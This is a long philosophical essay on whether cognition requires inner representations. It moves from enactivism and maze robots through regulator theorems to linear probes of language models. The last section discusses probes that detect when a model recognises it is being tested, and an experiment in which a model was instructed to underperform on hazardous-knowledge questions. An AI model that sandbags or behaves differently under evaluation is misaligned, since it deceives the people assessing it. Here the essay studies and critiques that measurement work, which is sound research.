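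If arithmetic is a social practice, why does it seem so much more objective than table manners? Hutto suggests the realist answer that arithmetical truths hold independently of the practice. Pantsar prefers to explain the objectivity by early abilities that all humans share and that constrain how arithmetic can develop. Pantsar's account is plausible for small collections of objects, but it explains less directly why everyone who multiplies two six-digit numbers correctly gets the same answer, since no infant can tell such quantities apart.

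Mental arithmetic is a harder case for this view because no public symbols are present. Degenaar and Myin suggest that people may acquire thinking skills by using public symbols and later exercise those skills without any symbols, either outside the head or inside it.

Suppose someone multiplies 47 by 6 in her head, using the method she learned on paper. Seven sixes are 42, so she keeps the 2 and carries the 4. Four sixes are 24, and adding the 4 gives 28, for an answer of 282. If she forgets the carry, she gets 242. With 43 × 6, she would carry 1 instead and get 258. Both calculations include the step "four sixes are 24", so during that step something about her must differ depending on whether she will add 4 or 1. On paper, the difference would be the small digit she writes for the carry.

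Without paper, she might whisper "carry four" or say it silently. The whisper would be an outer symbol, and the silent version would be re-enacted speech, which radical enactivists could probably accept. Degenaar and Myin's suggestion allows for neither. They would have to say that she is simply ready to go on to 28, much as a pianist's hand is ready for the next chord. This is believable for one well-practised carry. But if she can also report the digit, check it and use it in a different method, her readiness starts to look like a stand-in for the written 4, though not necessarily for the number.

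### Ryle's dispositions

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle defended a similar view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), and Hutto and Peeters count him among the forerunners of their account of memory. Ryle rejected the idea that an intelligent action must follow from an inner act of considering a rule. He argued that people can consider a rule well or badly, and that if doing it well required considering a further rule, they could never begin. He concluded that knowing how to do something does not depend on first knowing that certain things are true.

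Ryle appealed to dispositions instead of inner acts. Calling glass brittle means that it would break if struck, not that anything is going on inside it now. Human dispositions are more varied. Someone who knows French may read a menu, laugh at a joke or correct a friend's grammar, and no short list covers everything she might do. Ryle also observed that people learn to talk silently to themselves only after learning to talk aloud, which is close to Degenaar and Myin's suggestion.

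In *Knowing what*, Hutto uses Ryle's terms to distinguish his fellow enactivists, who base cognition on knowing how, from traditional cognitive scientists, who base it on knowing that. He thinks it is easy to slip back into the traditional view, and finds assumptions in O'Regan and Noë's theory of perception that threaten to turn it into a theory of rules and representations. For instance, if seeing requires knowing how stimulation will change when the eyes move, that can easily sound like knowledge of a rule.

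Ryle's regress is a good argument against requiring every intelligent act to begin with another intelligent act, but it has less force against hidden states that operate without anyone considering them. Describing a disposition also doesn't rule out that representations underlie it. Glass is brittle because of how its atoms are arranged, and a person may know the way to the station because her brain contains something like a map. Ryle was mainly explaining what people mean when they say that someone knows or remembers something. Radical enactivists also make a claim about how the brain contributes to knowing and remembering, and that claim needs separate evidence.

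### What radical enactivists concede

Salay, in *Representation*, accepts much of the case against representations in perception but holds that some thought uses them. She proposes two systems. The first is old and fast, is shared with many animals, and does not represent anything. When a dog barks at her, she backs away because the situation compels her to, without comparing the dog with remembered dogs. The second is a slower, human system that depends on language and uses representations, which lets people describe their experiences and plan better ways of dealing with dogs.

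Salay thinks perception cannot be representational, because nobody has given a satisfactory scientific account of representation. But she also thinks a view with no representations at all cannot explain reasoning and planning. She recognises that animals without language are a problem for her view. Scrub jays, for example, appear to remember what happened, where and when. The macaques that avoid well-connected rivals, and the young songbirds that match a song they last heard months ago, raise the same problem. If these animals use stand-ins for absent things, stand-ins do not depend on language.

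Radical enactivists agree with Salay that language brings content with it. They can say that the coffee shopper correctly believes she has run out of beans, and that someone who remembers her childhood walls as blue is wrong about them. But they deny that a physical item in the brain carries the content of either the belief or the memory. In their view, the content belongs to the person, who can make claims and answer for them because she takes part in shared practices.

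The fact that people think about tomorrow, or about numbers, therefore does not refute radical enactivism. The rats that Pfeiffer and Foster recorded are a better test, because a rat's neurons can fire in a sequence that traces a new route to a remembered well without help from language. Hutto and Myin could accept every measurement and still deny that the sequence is true or false of the arena. But if the rat uses the sequence as a map to choose its route, the sequence functions as a representation by Ramsey's standard, whether or not it has content in Hutto and Myin's demanding sense.

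## Whether an inner stand-in is ever strictly necessary: simulated agents and theorems

The firing sequences in rats are good evidence about how rats find chocolate, but they can't show that a rat, or anything else, needs an inner map to reach an absent target. Clark and Toribio didn't claim that such a stand-in is strictly necessary, though others have tried to refute or prove it. A single system that does a representation-hungry task with no stand-in would refute the claim. To prove it, someone would have to show mathematically that any system with certain abilities must contain a model of its surroundings.

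### Judging whether a rod will reach

People often seem to judge an action by imagining it first. Van Rooij, Bongers and Haselager (2002), in *A non-representational approach to imagined action*, handed participants a series of rods and asked whether they thought they could reach a distant object with each one. The rods got steadily longer in some series and shorter in others. The reach had not happened yet, so participants were thinking about something absent. An emulator theorist would say that each participant ran an inner model of her arm to see whether the rod would reach the object.

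Van Rooij and his colleagues' explanation does without such a model. They extended an existing dynamical model by Tuller and others, in which each answer is an attractor, and the range of states that lead to each answer changes as the rods change. A simple equation of this general kind is

dx/dt = k + x − x³

Here x is the participant's leaning, positive for "yes" and negative for "no", and k rises with the length of the rod. x always settles on "yes" if k is above about 0.385 and on "no" if k is below about −0.385. Between those values both answers are stable, so x stays on the side it is already on. A rod with k = 0.2 therefore gets a "no" when successive rods have been getting longer and a "yes" when they have been getting shorter. Van Rooij and colleagues report that their participants' judgements agreed with their own, fuller model.

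Nothing in such an equation depicts an arm stretching out, so the study shows how someone might explain a judgement about an imagined action without an inner rehearsal. It is weaker evidence that no rehearsal takes place, because an emulator that carried over part of its last estimate could also produce different answers for the same rod. An emulator's equation is also dynamical, so a model can be both dynamical and representational.

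The task also demands less internal representation than it appears to. The participant has to compare three lengths, all of them present: the rod in her hand, the distance to the object she sees, and her own arm. She may be able to see that the object is within reach, much as a walker sees that she will fit under an arch. This explanation would be harder to apply if she were answering the same question about a rod she held yesterday.

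### Robots that keep a record in where they stand

A T-maze is a corridor that ends in a junction, with a reward down one of the two arms. In a common version, a robot passes a light on its left or right near the start, and the reward is on the same side as the light. The light is out of range by the time the robot reaches the junction, so it is an absent target.

A robot with no memory acts only on what its sensors register at that moment. If its readings at the junction were the same whichever side the light had been on, it would always turn the same way and be right half the time. It can do better only if left-light and right-light trials leave some difference that lasts until it reaches the junction. Most people would expect that difference to be inside the robot.

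An inner stand-in is not always necessary. Facchin cites robots by Bovet and Pfeifer (2005) and by Carvalho and Nolfi (2016) that have no memory store but learn to solve fairly complex T-mazes, because their position relative to the walls preserves the information they need. Imagine a robot that has to turn at the junction towards the side where it earlier sensed a light. If it veers slightly towards the light and then follows the nearest wall, a light on the left brings it to the junction close to the left wall. It can then turn the correct way every time by turning towards the nearer wall.

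The robot is a better counterexample than the bartender's row of glasses because it starts to veer while the light is still on, so nothing inside it ever has to preserve which side the light was on. The strict claim that success with absent targets always requires an inner record is therefore false.

The trick doesn't scale well, though. One light on the left or right carries one bit of information, so two positions are enough. If the robot had to remember a sequence of lights, each further light would double the number of positions, and after ten it would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In a corridor a metre wide, those positions would be less than a millimetre apart. The record is also easy to destroy. If an experimenter moved the robot to the middle of the corridor after the light had gone, it would have to guess which way to turn, while a robot with an inner record would still turn the correct way.

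Clark and Toribio argued for an item inside the system, but the robot's position is a relation between the robot and the maze. One could still call the position a stand-in for the light, because it varies with the side the light was on, outlasts the light, and guides the turn. Anyone who accepts it as a representation, however, has given up the claim that representations have to be internal.

### Evolved agents that sort shapes

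There are also existence proofs for abstract targets. Facchin mentions simple artificial agents, described by Nolfi in 2002, that tell apart objects whose signals largely overlap. They do this by manipulating the objects or the signals they receive from them. Randall Beer, an influential sceptic about representation, created the best-known agents of this type. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, he studied a simulated agent that catches circular objects and avoids diamond-shaped ones.

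A genetic algorithm produced the agent's small network. The algorithm tests many random networks, keeps the best, copies them with small random changes, and repeats this over many generations, so nobody programmed the agent to recognise circles. The agent moves from side to side as an object falls towards it, so its own movements affect what it senses next. Beer used dynamical systems theory to explain the agent's success, by following how the agent and its surroundings change together instead of looking for an inner symbol for "circle".

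In *Representations in Dynamical Embodied Agents*, Mirolli (2012) applied Beer's own method to the question. He built agents for simple categorisation tasks and checked whether their internal states represented anything, taking "representing" to mean "standing in". In his first experiment he found no representation. He did not take this to support the sceptics, because agents with no internal states at all could also do very well on the task, which made it too simple to show whether harder tasks require representation.

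Mirolli then made the task more "representationally hungry" with a simple change, and this time the agents' internal states did qualify as representations. He concluded that the embodied, dynamical approach would benefit from being reconciled with the notion of representation.

This is decent support for Clark and Toribio's 1994 claim. One researcher, using one definition, found no stand-ins when the task was easy and found them when it was more representation-hungry, so his enthusiasm for representations doesn't explain the difference. But the experiment doesn't show that every agent would need stand-ins for the second kind of task. Similarly, someone who had only seen robots with memory solve a T-maze might well have concluded, wrongly, that memory was necessary.

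### How one mechanism gets two descriptions

Suppose an evolved agent has a unit that switches on when a circle passes its sensors and stays on until the agent has caught the circle. Two researchers have recorded every value in the network and agree on them all. One says the unit stands in for the circle while the circle is out of range. The other says there is nothing to explain beyond the circle changing the unit and the unit changing the motors.

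Their disagreement comes from how much each of them packs into "standing in":

- If it is enough that a state varies with the target, outlasts its signal and guides behaviour, the unit is a stand-in.
- If the state must also be map-like, a single unit that is either on or off does not qualify.
- If it must be true or false, radical enactivists will deny that any state of such a simple agent qualifies.

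Mirolli's phrase "standing in" leaves room for at least the first two readings. Ramsey and the neuroscientist John Krakauer would want more evidence before anyone used the word "representation". Sprevak and Fallon report in *Intro to the Symposium* that Ramsey and Krakauer argue that treating neural states as mere "causal mediators" can explain and predict just as much as calling them representations. Both researchers in the example would make the same predictions about what happens if someone switches the unit on by hand.

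The philosopher Matej Kohar (2023) gives the sceptical researcher a more general argument, based on mechanistic explanation. This kind of explanation accounts for what a system does by describing its parts, what each part does and how they are organised, as a clockmaker might explain a clock. Kohar uses it to support the view that neuroscience can explain cognition without referring to the content of representations. The argument has some merit. The unit drives the motors because of its electrical state, and the fact that it is about a circle adds nothing to that effect. Similarly, tomorrow's coffee is not one of the parts of the shopper's brain.

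On this approach, a non-representational mechanism for higher cognition could be more complex than a reflex or the mechanism that steers a maze robot. Its inner states could last for months, combine with one another and guide hundreds of different actions. It would still be non-representational if a full explanation of how it works did not mention what those states are about. Kohar took up higher cognition in a 2025 article, *The Scaling-Up Problem from a Mechanistic Point of View*. Facchin lists the article among the attempts to answer Clark and Toribio, and says that such attempts have not yet convinced representationalists.

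It is easy to see why they are unconvinced. A locksmith can explain how a key turns a lock by describing the notches and pins, but someone who describes only the key can't explain why it opens that lock and not the one next door. Similarly, a description of the shopper's neurons might explain each of her movements and still leave it looking like a coincidence that she ends up with coffee. A representationalist will say that the content of her inner states explains why her movements lead to coffee, while Kohar's side can say that learning does, since earlier trips to the shop shaped the neurons. But both sides then accept lasting, organised inner states that guide behaviour towards something absent, and many representationalists never wanted much more than that.

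### What the good regulator theorem proves

A theorem showing that every competent agent must have an inner model would settle the question without any argument over examples. Readers have often credited Roger Conant and Ross Ashby with such a result, in their 1970 paper "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." A regulator is anything that acts to keep some outcome steady. Watt's governor is one, so on the natural reading of the title it would have to be a model of the steam engine.

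The theorem itself is more modest. As *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states it, an optimal regulator makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible, and the simplest of the optimal regulators must be a "homomorphic image" of the system. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome Z is:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

A small example shows what this comes to. A house has a heater, and the temperature indoors depends on the heater and the weather:

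| | Heater on | Heater off |
|---|---|---|
| Cold day | 20 °C | 10 °C |
| Warm day | 30 °C | 20 °C |

Suppose cold and warm days are equally common. If the heater is always on, the house is at 20 or 30 degrees with equal probability, and the entropy is 1 bit. If the heater is on only on cold days, the house is always at 20 degrees and the entropy is zero, which is the best possible.

If the owner has a gas heater and an electric one that warm the house equally well, he could toss a coin on cold days to choose between them. This regulator would also be optimal, but the coin is an unnecessary complication. Without it, he has a rule that assigns one response to each kind of day, which is all that "model" means in the theorem.

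Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that Conant and Ashby therefore didn't prove what their title claims. Their result covers only regulators that are not needlessly complex, so it doesn't apply to the owner with the coin, who is still a good regulator.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, raise the more damaging objection that the rule can be the same for every state. If the house were so well insulated that it stayed at 20 degrees with the heater off, the best rule would be to leave the heater off whatever the weather. The theorem would count this rule as a model of the weather, although it contains no information about the weather. Low entropy is also an odd standard of success, since a house that stays at 5 degrees all winter has a perfectly predictable temperature.

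For the question of absent targets, the original theorem's biggest limitation is its assumption that the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state. Since nothing is ever hidden from the regulator, the theorem could not show that dealing with absent things requires a stand-in, even if "model" meant something richer.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to prove the stronger claim that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. They present this partly as an answer to Brooks, who suggested that the world could serve as its own best model.

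People now use "world model" for many things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among them, and adds that one can even view an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, as implicitly containing a model of the world. Richens and colleagues define a world model precisely, as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Someone with all these probabilities could simulate the environment.

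The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities do not change over time.
- The agent observes the state of the environment completely.
- The agent's policy takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action, with no randomness.
- The agent is competent. For every goal with up to n sub-goals in sequence, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

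Here n is the goal depth and δ is the failure rate. Some goals are either-or, such as mending a machine or finding an engineer. The agent can have any architecture and any training.

The proof depends on the either-or goals. Suppose a sticky door opens on 80% of pushes. The experimenter gives the agent a goal with two ways to achieve it. The agent can commit to a run of ten pushes in which the door opens at most r times, or to one in which it opens more than r times. When r is 7, "more than seven" is better, with a 68% chance of success. When r is 8, "at most eight" is better, with a 62% chance. An ideal agent therefore switches from "more than" to "at most" when r goes from 7 to 8.

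An ideal agent would switch at this point only if the door's chance of opening were between about 0.74 and 0.84, so the experimenter can learn this range from the agent's choices, without pushing the door or looking inside the agent. Longer runs of pushes narrow the range, and the same procedure works for every other action and state. An agent that sometimes fails may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

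The theorem puts a limit on the error. If P̂ is the estimate that an observer recovers from the agent's policy, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For the door, P is 0.8, so 2P(1 − P) = 0.32. With a goal depth of 101 and a failure rate of 10%, the largest possible error is √(0.32 / (100 × 0.9)) ≈ 0.06. The observer can then be sure that the estimate lies between 0.74 and 0.86. Other combinations give these limits:

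| Goal depth n | Failure rate 10% | Failure rate 50% | Failure rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | no useful limit |
| 11 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Making n − 1 a hundred times larger divides the limit by ten. Even an agent that does a tenth as well as the best possible one reveals a fairly accurate model if its goals are long enough.

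The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the door comes off its hinges on 1% of pushes, the limit on the error at a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 10% is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability of 0.01. The agent could behave as though this never happened, or as though it happened more than twice as often as it does, and still be as competent as the theorem requires. Richens and colleagues accept that such agents need only learn the more common transitions.

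Real agents rarely meet a standard of competence for every goal, so the researchers also tried a relaxed version of the procedure on agents that did not meet it. They trained agents on increasing amounts of experience in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which strictly speaking makes the theorem's limit on error useless. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem would suggest. This is encouraging, though a 20-state environment is far simpler than an everyday setting such as a kitchen.

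### Agents that look only one step ahead

At a goal depth of 1, the formula divides by zero and sets no limit. Richens and colleagues proved that this is a fact about such agents rather than a weakness in their proof. Their second theorem shows that if an agent pursues only what its next action will bring about, no procedure can recover anything about the probabilities from its policy, even if the agent is optimal.

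This is because someone who wants to get outside with a single push only has to know which of two doors is more likely to open. She will push the same door whether the chances are 80% and 30% or 51% and 50%, so her choice does not reveal the exact chances. These start to matter with goals that take more steps, because she has to compare sequences of risks.

This exception covers much of what anti-representationalists based their case on. A robot that turns away from a wall whenever it gets too close is doing something very like pursuing an immediate goal, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to have a world model. That is consistent with Brooks's view of such robots and with Clark and Toribio's. But the theorem separates cases by how many steps ahead the agent has to look, while Clark and Toribio separated them by whether the target sends a signal.

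### Why the theorem need not locate anything inside

Richens and colleagues recover the model from the agent's policy alone, without using its activations. They consider this an advantage because the procedure works even on an agent whose inner workings are secret. They also say they have proved that a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

Other researchers have repeated the result without that qualification. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites it as proof that world models are "not merely as useful but as necessary for general-purpose agents". This is correct as a claim about information, under the theorem's assumptions. But readers could easily take it to mean that such an agent has a world model inside it and consults that model, which does not follow.

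An agent could consist of an enormous table that lists the best action for every goal and every history. It would only look up the right entry and act on it. Its policy would be the same as that of an agent that plans with an accurate map, so an observer would recover the same world model from both. But no part of the table stands in for the door. The entry for r = 7 is "go for more than seven", the entry for r = 8 is "go for at most eight", and the observer gets the figure of 80% only by comparing the two. The observer builds the model by combining many of the agent's answers, which the agent itself may never do.

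Nobody could build such a table in practice. An environment with 20 states has 20⁵ = 3.2 million possible ordered lists of five states to visit, and about 5 trillion possible choices between two of those lists. An agent with limited memory and experience has to make those choices using something much more compact, and a map of the environment is a very good candidate. The same reasoning favoured a map over 1,260 separate habits in the rat's arena. It makes an inner model likely, but it depends on facts about memory and learning that are not part of the theorem.

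Richens and colleagues write that, since a network's activations determine its policy, the activations of any sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model. This is true only in a weak sense. The network has to preserve enough information to make the right choices across all possible goals, but while it is dealing with any one goal, its activations only have to determine one action. The information about the door could be spread through the network's fixed connections, which Facchin denied were representations when he discussed the sonar network. Finding out whether a network computes anything like "80%" along the way requires looking inside it, as some researchers have done with networks that play games.

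The assumption that the agent observes everything also limits what the theorem implies about absence. In the T-maze, the robot at the junction can no longer observe the light. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the policy depend on the whole history, so the agent is simply given a perfect record of the past. The theorem therefore doesn't specify where that record is kept, and the robot's position could serve as the record. Richens and colleagues wrote that it wasn't clear what an agent would have to learn about the hidden parts of a partly observed environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to such environments.

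The theorem does apply to another kind of absent target, the possible outcomes of the agent's actions. A door that an action would open is still closed when the agent chooses, and it may never open. An agent that can meet thousands of different goals while observing only the present state must already carry much of the information about these outcomes. This constrains anti-representationalists, but they can usually accept it because they already grant that learning changes an agent.

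### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo and colleagues also prove that every good regulator has a model, but in their theorem this means that an observer can interpret the regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as new signals arrive. The observer decides where the regulator ends and its environment begins, what the regulator is trying to do, and how to interpret its states.

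A thermostat shows how the interpretation works. Suppose a room warms one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off when the room reaches 22 degrees, turns it on when the room falls to 20, and otherwise leaves the heater as it is. If the room starts at 20 degrees with the heater on, its temperature goes to 21, 22, 21, and back to 20, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

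Virgo and colleagues call the situations that count as success the good set. Here it contains every situation in which the room is between 20 and 22 degrees. Within it they look for a regulating set R, a collection of situations that the system never leaves once it is in one of them. The thermostat's four situations form such a set. The observer then reads a belief off each state x of the agent, by collecting every state y of the environment that occurs with it in R:

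ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }

The heater is on only when the room is at 20 or 21 degrees, so the observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 20 or 21, and "off" as the belief that it is at 21 or 22. These beliefs change sensibly. A person who knew that the room was at 20 or 21 and that the heater was running would expect 21 or 22 a minute later. If the sensor then registered 22, she would be certain that it was 22. The thermostat switches to "off", which means only "21 or 22", so it loses some precision. The theorem allows this loss of precision but not a belief that rules out the truth.

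Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that always imply that its goal is met. The result doesn't require Conant and Ashby's assumptions about simplicity or perfect knowledge, but it covers only deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. It would apply to a step-by-step simulation of Watt's governor, so an observer could interpret that simulation as having beliefs about an engine's speed.

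Because the theorem is this general, the model can be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop. It has only one state, so its "belief" is always that the door is where it should be and will stay there. The theorem permits this interpretation, but they don't recommend taking it seriously. A detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects is at the other extreme. Her state depends on what she has found out, and the beliefs that the theorem assigns to her should be close to what she actually knows. Many agents fall between these extremes.

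The maze robot is one of them, and it shows how little the theorem implies about inner records. We can treat the robot's position as part of its environment, as Virgo and colleagues allow, and its latest sensor reading as its only inner state. On successful runs, the robot gets the reading "left wall close" at the junction only when the reward is on the left. An observer can therefore interpret that reading as the belief that the reward is on the left. Under this interpretation, the robot has a belief about something it cannot sense, and its beliefs change as a sensible person's would, even though the information about the reward was held in its position in the corridor and not in any internal memory.

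Richens and colleagues wanted to avoid models that exist only because an observer attributes them to an agent. They note that some older theorems allow an observer to assign beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts at random, which needs no model. The probabilities that Richens and colleagues recover have to match the real environment, so the observer isn't free to choose them. But the table that lists every answer would pass their test, and the maze robot passes Virgo and colleagues' test.

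Virgo and colleagues don't think attributed beliefs are arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of how the agent and its environment behave, and some interpretations are more useful than others. They suggest that the useful ones belong to agents whose inner states are closely "intertwined" with their surroundings, though they leave an exact measure of this for later work. To go further, a representationalist would have to vary the agent's inner states while holding its surroundings fixed. If a robot had an inner record of the light, editing that record would change its turn. The memoryless robot has no such record to edit, though moving it to the other wall would change its turn.

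## What a probe can show if the capacity needs no internal representation

If a maze robot had an inner record of the light, editing that record would change its turn. Researchers can run this kind of experiment on a language model, a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, because they can record and change any number it computes. They often start with a linear probe, which they might use to check whether the model's activations differ between test prompts and prompts from ordinary users.

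Being part of a test is an abstract property, much like belonging to the pope. Tests can be exam questions, coding tasks or invented emails, and they share no common wording. The arguments against internal representations give reasons to doubt both that a successful probe shows the model has a stand-in for being tested and that an unsuccessful one shows it can't recognise tests.

### How a probe is built

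Researchers collect two sets of prompts, run the model on all of them and record the activations at one layer. The simplest probe is the difference between the two averages:

d = (1/n) Σ h(tᵢ) − (1/m) Σ h(oⱼ)

Here h(t) is the list of activations for a test prompt, h(o) is the list for an ordinary prompt, and n and m are the numbers of prompts in the two sets. The result, d, is a list of the same length, which researchers treat as a direction. To score a new prompt x, they multiply each of its activations by the matching number in d and add up the products:

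s(x) = d · h(x)

Researchers can train a classifier to find the weights that best separate the two sets, instead of subtracting averages. Either way, they should test the probe on prompts they did not use to build it.

The usual measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt, with ties counting as half. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

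The formula leaves many choices to researchers. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) took a difference of means at each of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for each of six training sets, which gave them 480 probes. One pair of training prompts contained the same question about being tested, followed by the answer "yes" in one prompt and "no" in the other. To classify a new prompt, they averaged its score over all its tokens (words or pieces of words) and compared the average with a threshold.

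For each training set, they then kept the layer with the highest AUROC on a public collection of test and ordinary prompts. They report AUROCs for these layers on the same collection, so the values are probably slightly inflated, though they also tried the probes on other datasets. The probe they used in their later experiments had an AUROC of 0.816.

### A probe that reads only the format

Suppose that 90 out of 100 test prompts are multiple-choice questions, but only 10 out of 100 ordinary prompts are. One activation is 1 for a multiple-choice question and 0 for anything else. Another has nothing to do with tests and averages 0.4 in both sets. The difference of means is then

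d = (0.9, 0.4) − (0.1, 0.4) = (0.8, 0)

This probe scores every multiple-choice question 0.8 and every other prompt 0. If the researcher counts anything above 0.4 as a test, the probe classifies 90 of the test prompts and 90 of the ordinary ones correctly, so its accuracy is 90%. Its AUROC is also 0.90.

Now suppose she balances the format, so that half the prompts in each set are multiple choice. The same probe gets 50 test prompts and 50 ordinary prompts right, which is 50%, no better than chance. If she rebuilt the probe from the balanced prompts, d would be (0, 0).

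Something similar may have happened with real probes. The collection that Nguyen and colleagues used for scoring contrasts synthetic multiple-choice questions with real user requests. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a classifier on the words in 400 of these prompts, without any activations. It reached an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts. Words such as "choice" and "choices" predicted a test, while "write" and "message" predicted an ordinary request.

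Nguyen and colleagues had compared their probe with simpler methods. A random direction had an AUROC of 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and a count of special characters 0.598. They concluded that the probe was picking up meaningful features rather than accidental ones. These checks were sensible, but none tested the effect of wording, and Noël found that length was a poor predictor on this collection anyway. The word classifier's higher score means that a high score on this collection is weak evidence of anything beyond a difference in wording. It does not make the word classifier the better detector, because that classifier learned from labels in the same collection, which gave it an advantage over the probe.

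Format can still be a legitimate clue, since a person can recognise an exam by its multiple-choice questions. But Clark and Toribio were interested in a state that brings together many different signs of the same thing. A state that registers only format is more like one that registers only the pope's ring.

### Control tasks and information that goes unused

A sufficiently flexible classifier can learn meaningless labels. To account for this, *Designing and interpreting probes with control tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes giving inputs random labels and training the same kind of probe to predict them. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real labels minus its score on the random ones. A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so most of its success could come from the classifier's own learning. A probe that scores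 93% and 55% has a selectivity of 38 points, so its result is more informative about the activations.

A difference of means is much less able to memorise labels, but a researcher can still inflate its score by choosing the best layer. Several studies of evaluation awareness report the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| across layers. Suppose a meaningless direction has a 10% chance of reaching some impressive value at any one layer. If layers were independent, its chance of reaching that value in at least one of 24 layers would be 1 − 0.9²⁴, or about 92%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 10%.

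Noël adapted the control task to this kind of probe. One research group had released a probe built from 204 questions, each with two opposite answers. It was the average of the differences aᵢ − bᵢ between the activations for the two answers. Noël multiplied each difference by a random sign, sᵢ = +1 or −1:

d(s) = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

Scrambling the direction keeps the questions and the method but removes whatever gave the direction its meaning. Across four models and two prompt layouts, the scrambled directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. Noël presents this as a criticism of the measurement and takes no position on whether the models represent the fact that they are being tested.

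Even a selective probe may read information that the model never uses. *Probing the probing paradigm* (Ravichander et al., 2021) found that models can encode properties of language that their task does not require. In *Amnesic probing*, Elazar et al. (2021) removed a property from a model's activations and checked whether its predictions changed. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much the model relied on it.

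A probe may find information in a language model's activations that the model isn't using for the task, just as anyone can read the sender's address on a parcel, though the driver goes by the recipient's. The activations preserve a great deal about the text because almost any detail might matter for a later word.

### When a probe finds nothing

A probe can also miss information that the activations contain. Suppose two activations are equal for every test prompt, either (0, 0) or (1, 1), and different for every ordinary prompt, either (0, 1) or (1, 0). If the two patterns in each set are equally common, both sets average (0.5, 0.5), so the difference of means is zero. No other direction separates the two sets, although a later layer could separate them by computing whether the two activations match.

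A researcher can fix this with a better classifier. The representation-dispensing arguments suggest further reasons why someone might find no common state for tests in a model that can recognise them:

- **Separate responses.** The model might refuse more often when it meets exam wording, and write more formally when it meets an invented email, without any state that both kinds of prompt share. It would be like the housekeeper who has a separate habit for each of the pope's belongings.
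- **Information in the text.** If a model writes early in its reasoning that a task looks artificial, it can go back to that sentence later. A probe applied to the passages in between may find nothing, much as nobody would find a record of the light inside the memoryless robot.
- **Dispositions.** A model's connections might dispose it to respond to tests in certain circumstances, even if the researcher's prompts never set off that response.

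However, information theory limits how much information about the prompt can be missing from the activations. Suppose that test and ordinary prompts are equally common, and that the model refuses 90% of the test prompts and 10% of the ordinary ones. Whether it refuses then carries about 0.53 bits of information about which kind of prompt it received. A prompt affects the output only through the activations at each layer. The data processing inequality, which Thomson and Piccinini applied to the remembering monkeys, therefore implies that the full set of activations at each layer carries at least 0.53 bits of that information.

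A researcher who sees this difference in behaviour but no difference in the activations has therefore missed something. An anti-representationalist can accept this, because the 0.53 bits might be information about exam wording, and a state can carry that information without standing in for anything. The inequality doesn't apply when a model behaves the same way in both cases, so it can't reveal a capacity that the model has but isn't using.

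### What success and steering add

A successful probe on balanced prompts shows that something inside the model varies with the property. That makes it a correlate, and a correlate may be no more than a spark plug's firing rate or a bruised knee. Steering can provide better evidence because it changes the model instead of only reading from it. The researcher replaces the activations h with

h′ = h + αd

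where α sets the strength and sign of the change.

If the output changes in the expected way, the direction has a causal influence on it. But a mere relay, like the two wires behind the broken doorbell button, also has a causal influence. An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues illustrates that the size of an effect isn't a reliable guide to what a direction is about, either.

They gave Llama 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It normally answered 58.6% correctly, but only 15.6% when they instructed it to underperform. They then tried to reverse the drop, and measured success as

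recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6%) / (58.6% − 15.6%)

Steering with their probe directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, or about two percentage points. They also steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Features related to deception or testing recovered up to 25%. But a feature labelled as Japanese emoticons and cute text expressions, which they included as an unrelated control, recovered 21.8%. Adding a suffix about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%.

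A probe can thus separate two kinds of prompt fairly well even though steering along its direction has almost no effect on a behaviour one would expect to depend on the difference. This doesn't prove that the model makes no use of the direction. The researchers tried only a few steering strengths, and they had told the model to underperform, so whether it registered a test might not have mattered. The emoticon result is just as hard to interpret. Perhaps the change disrupted the instruction to underperform, but no one would conclude from it that the feature stands in for being tested.

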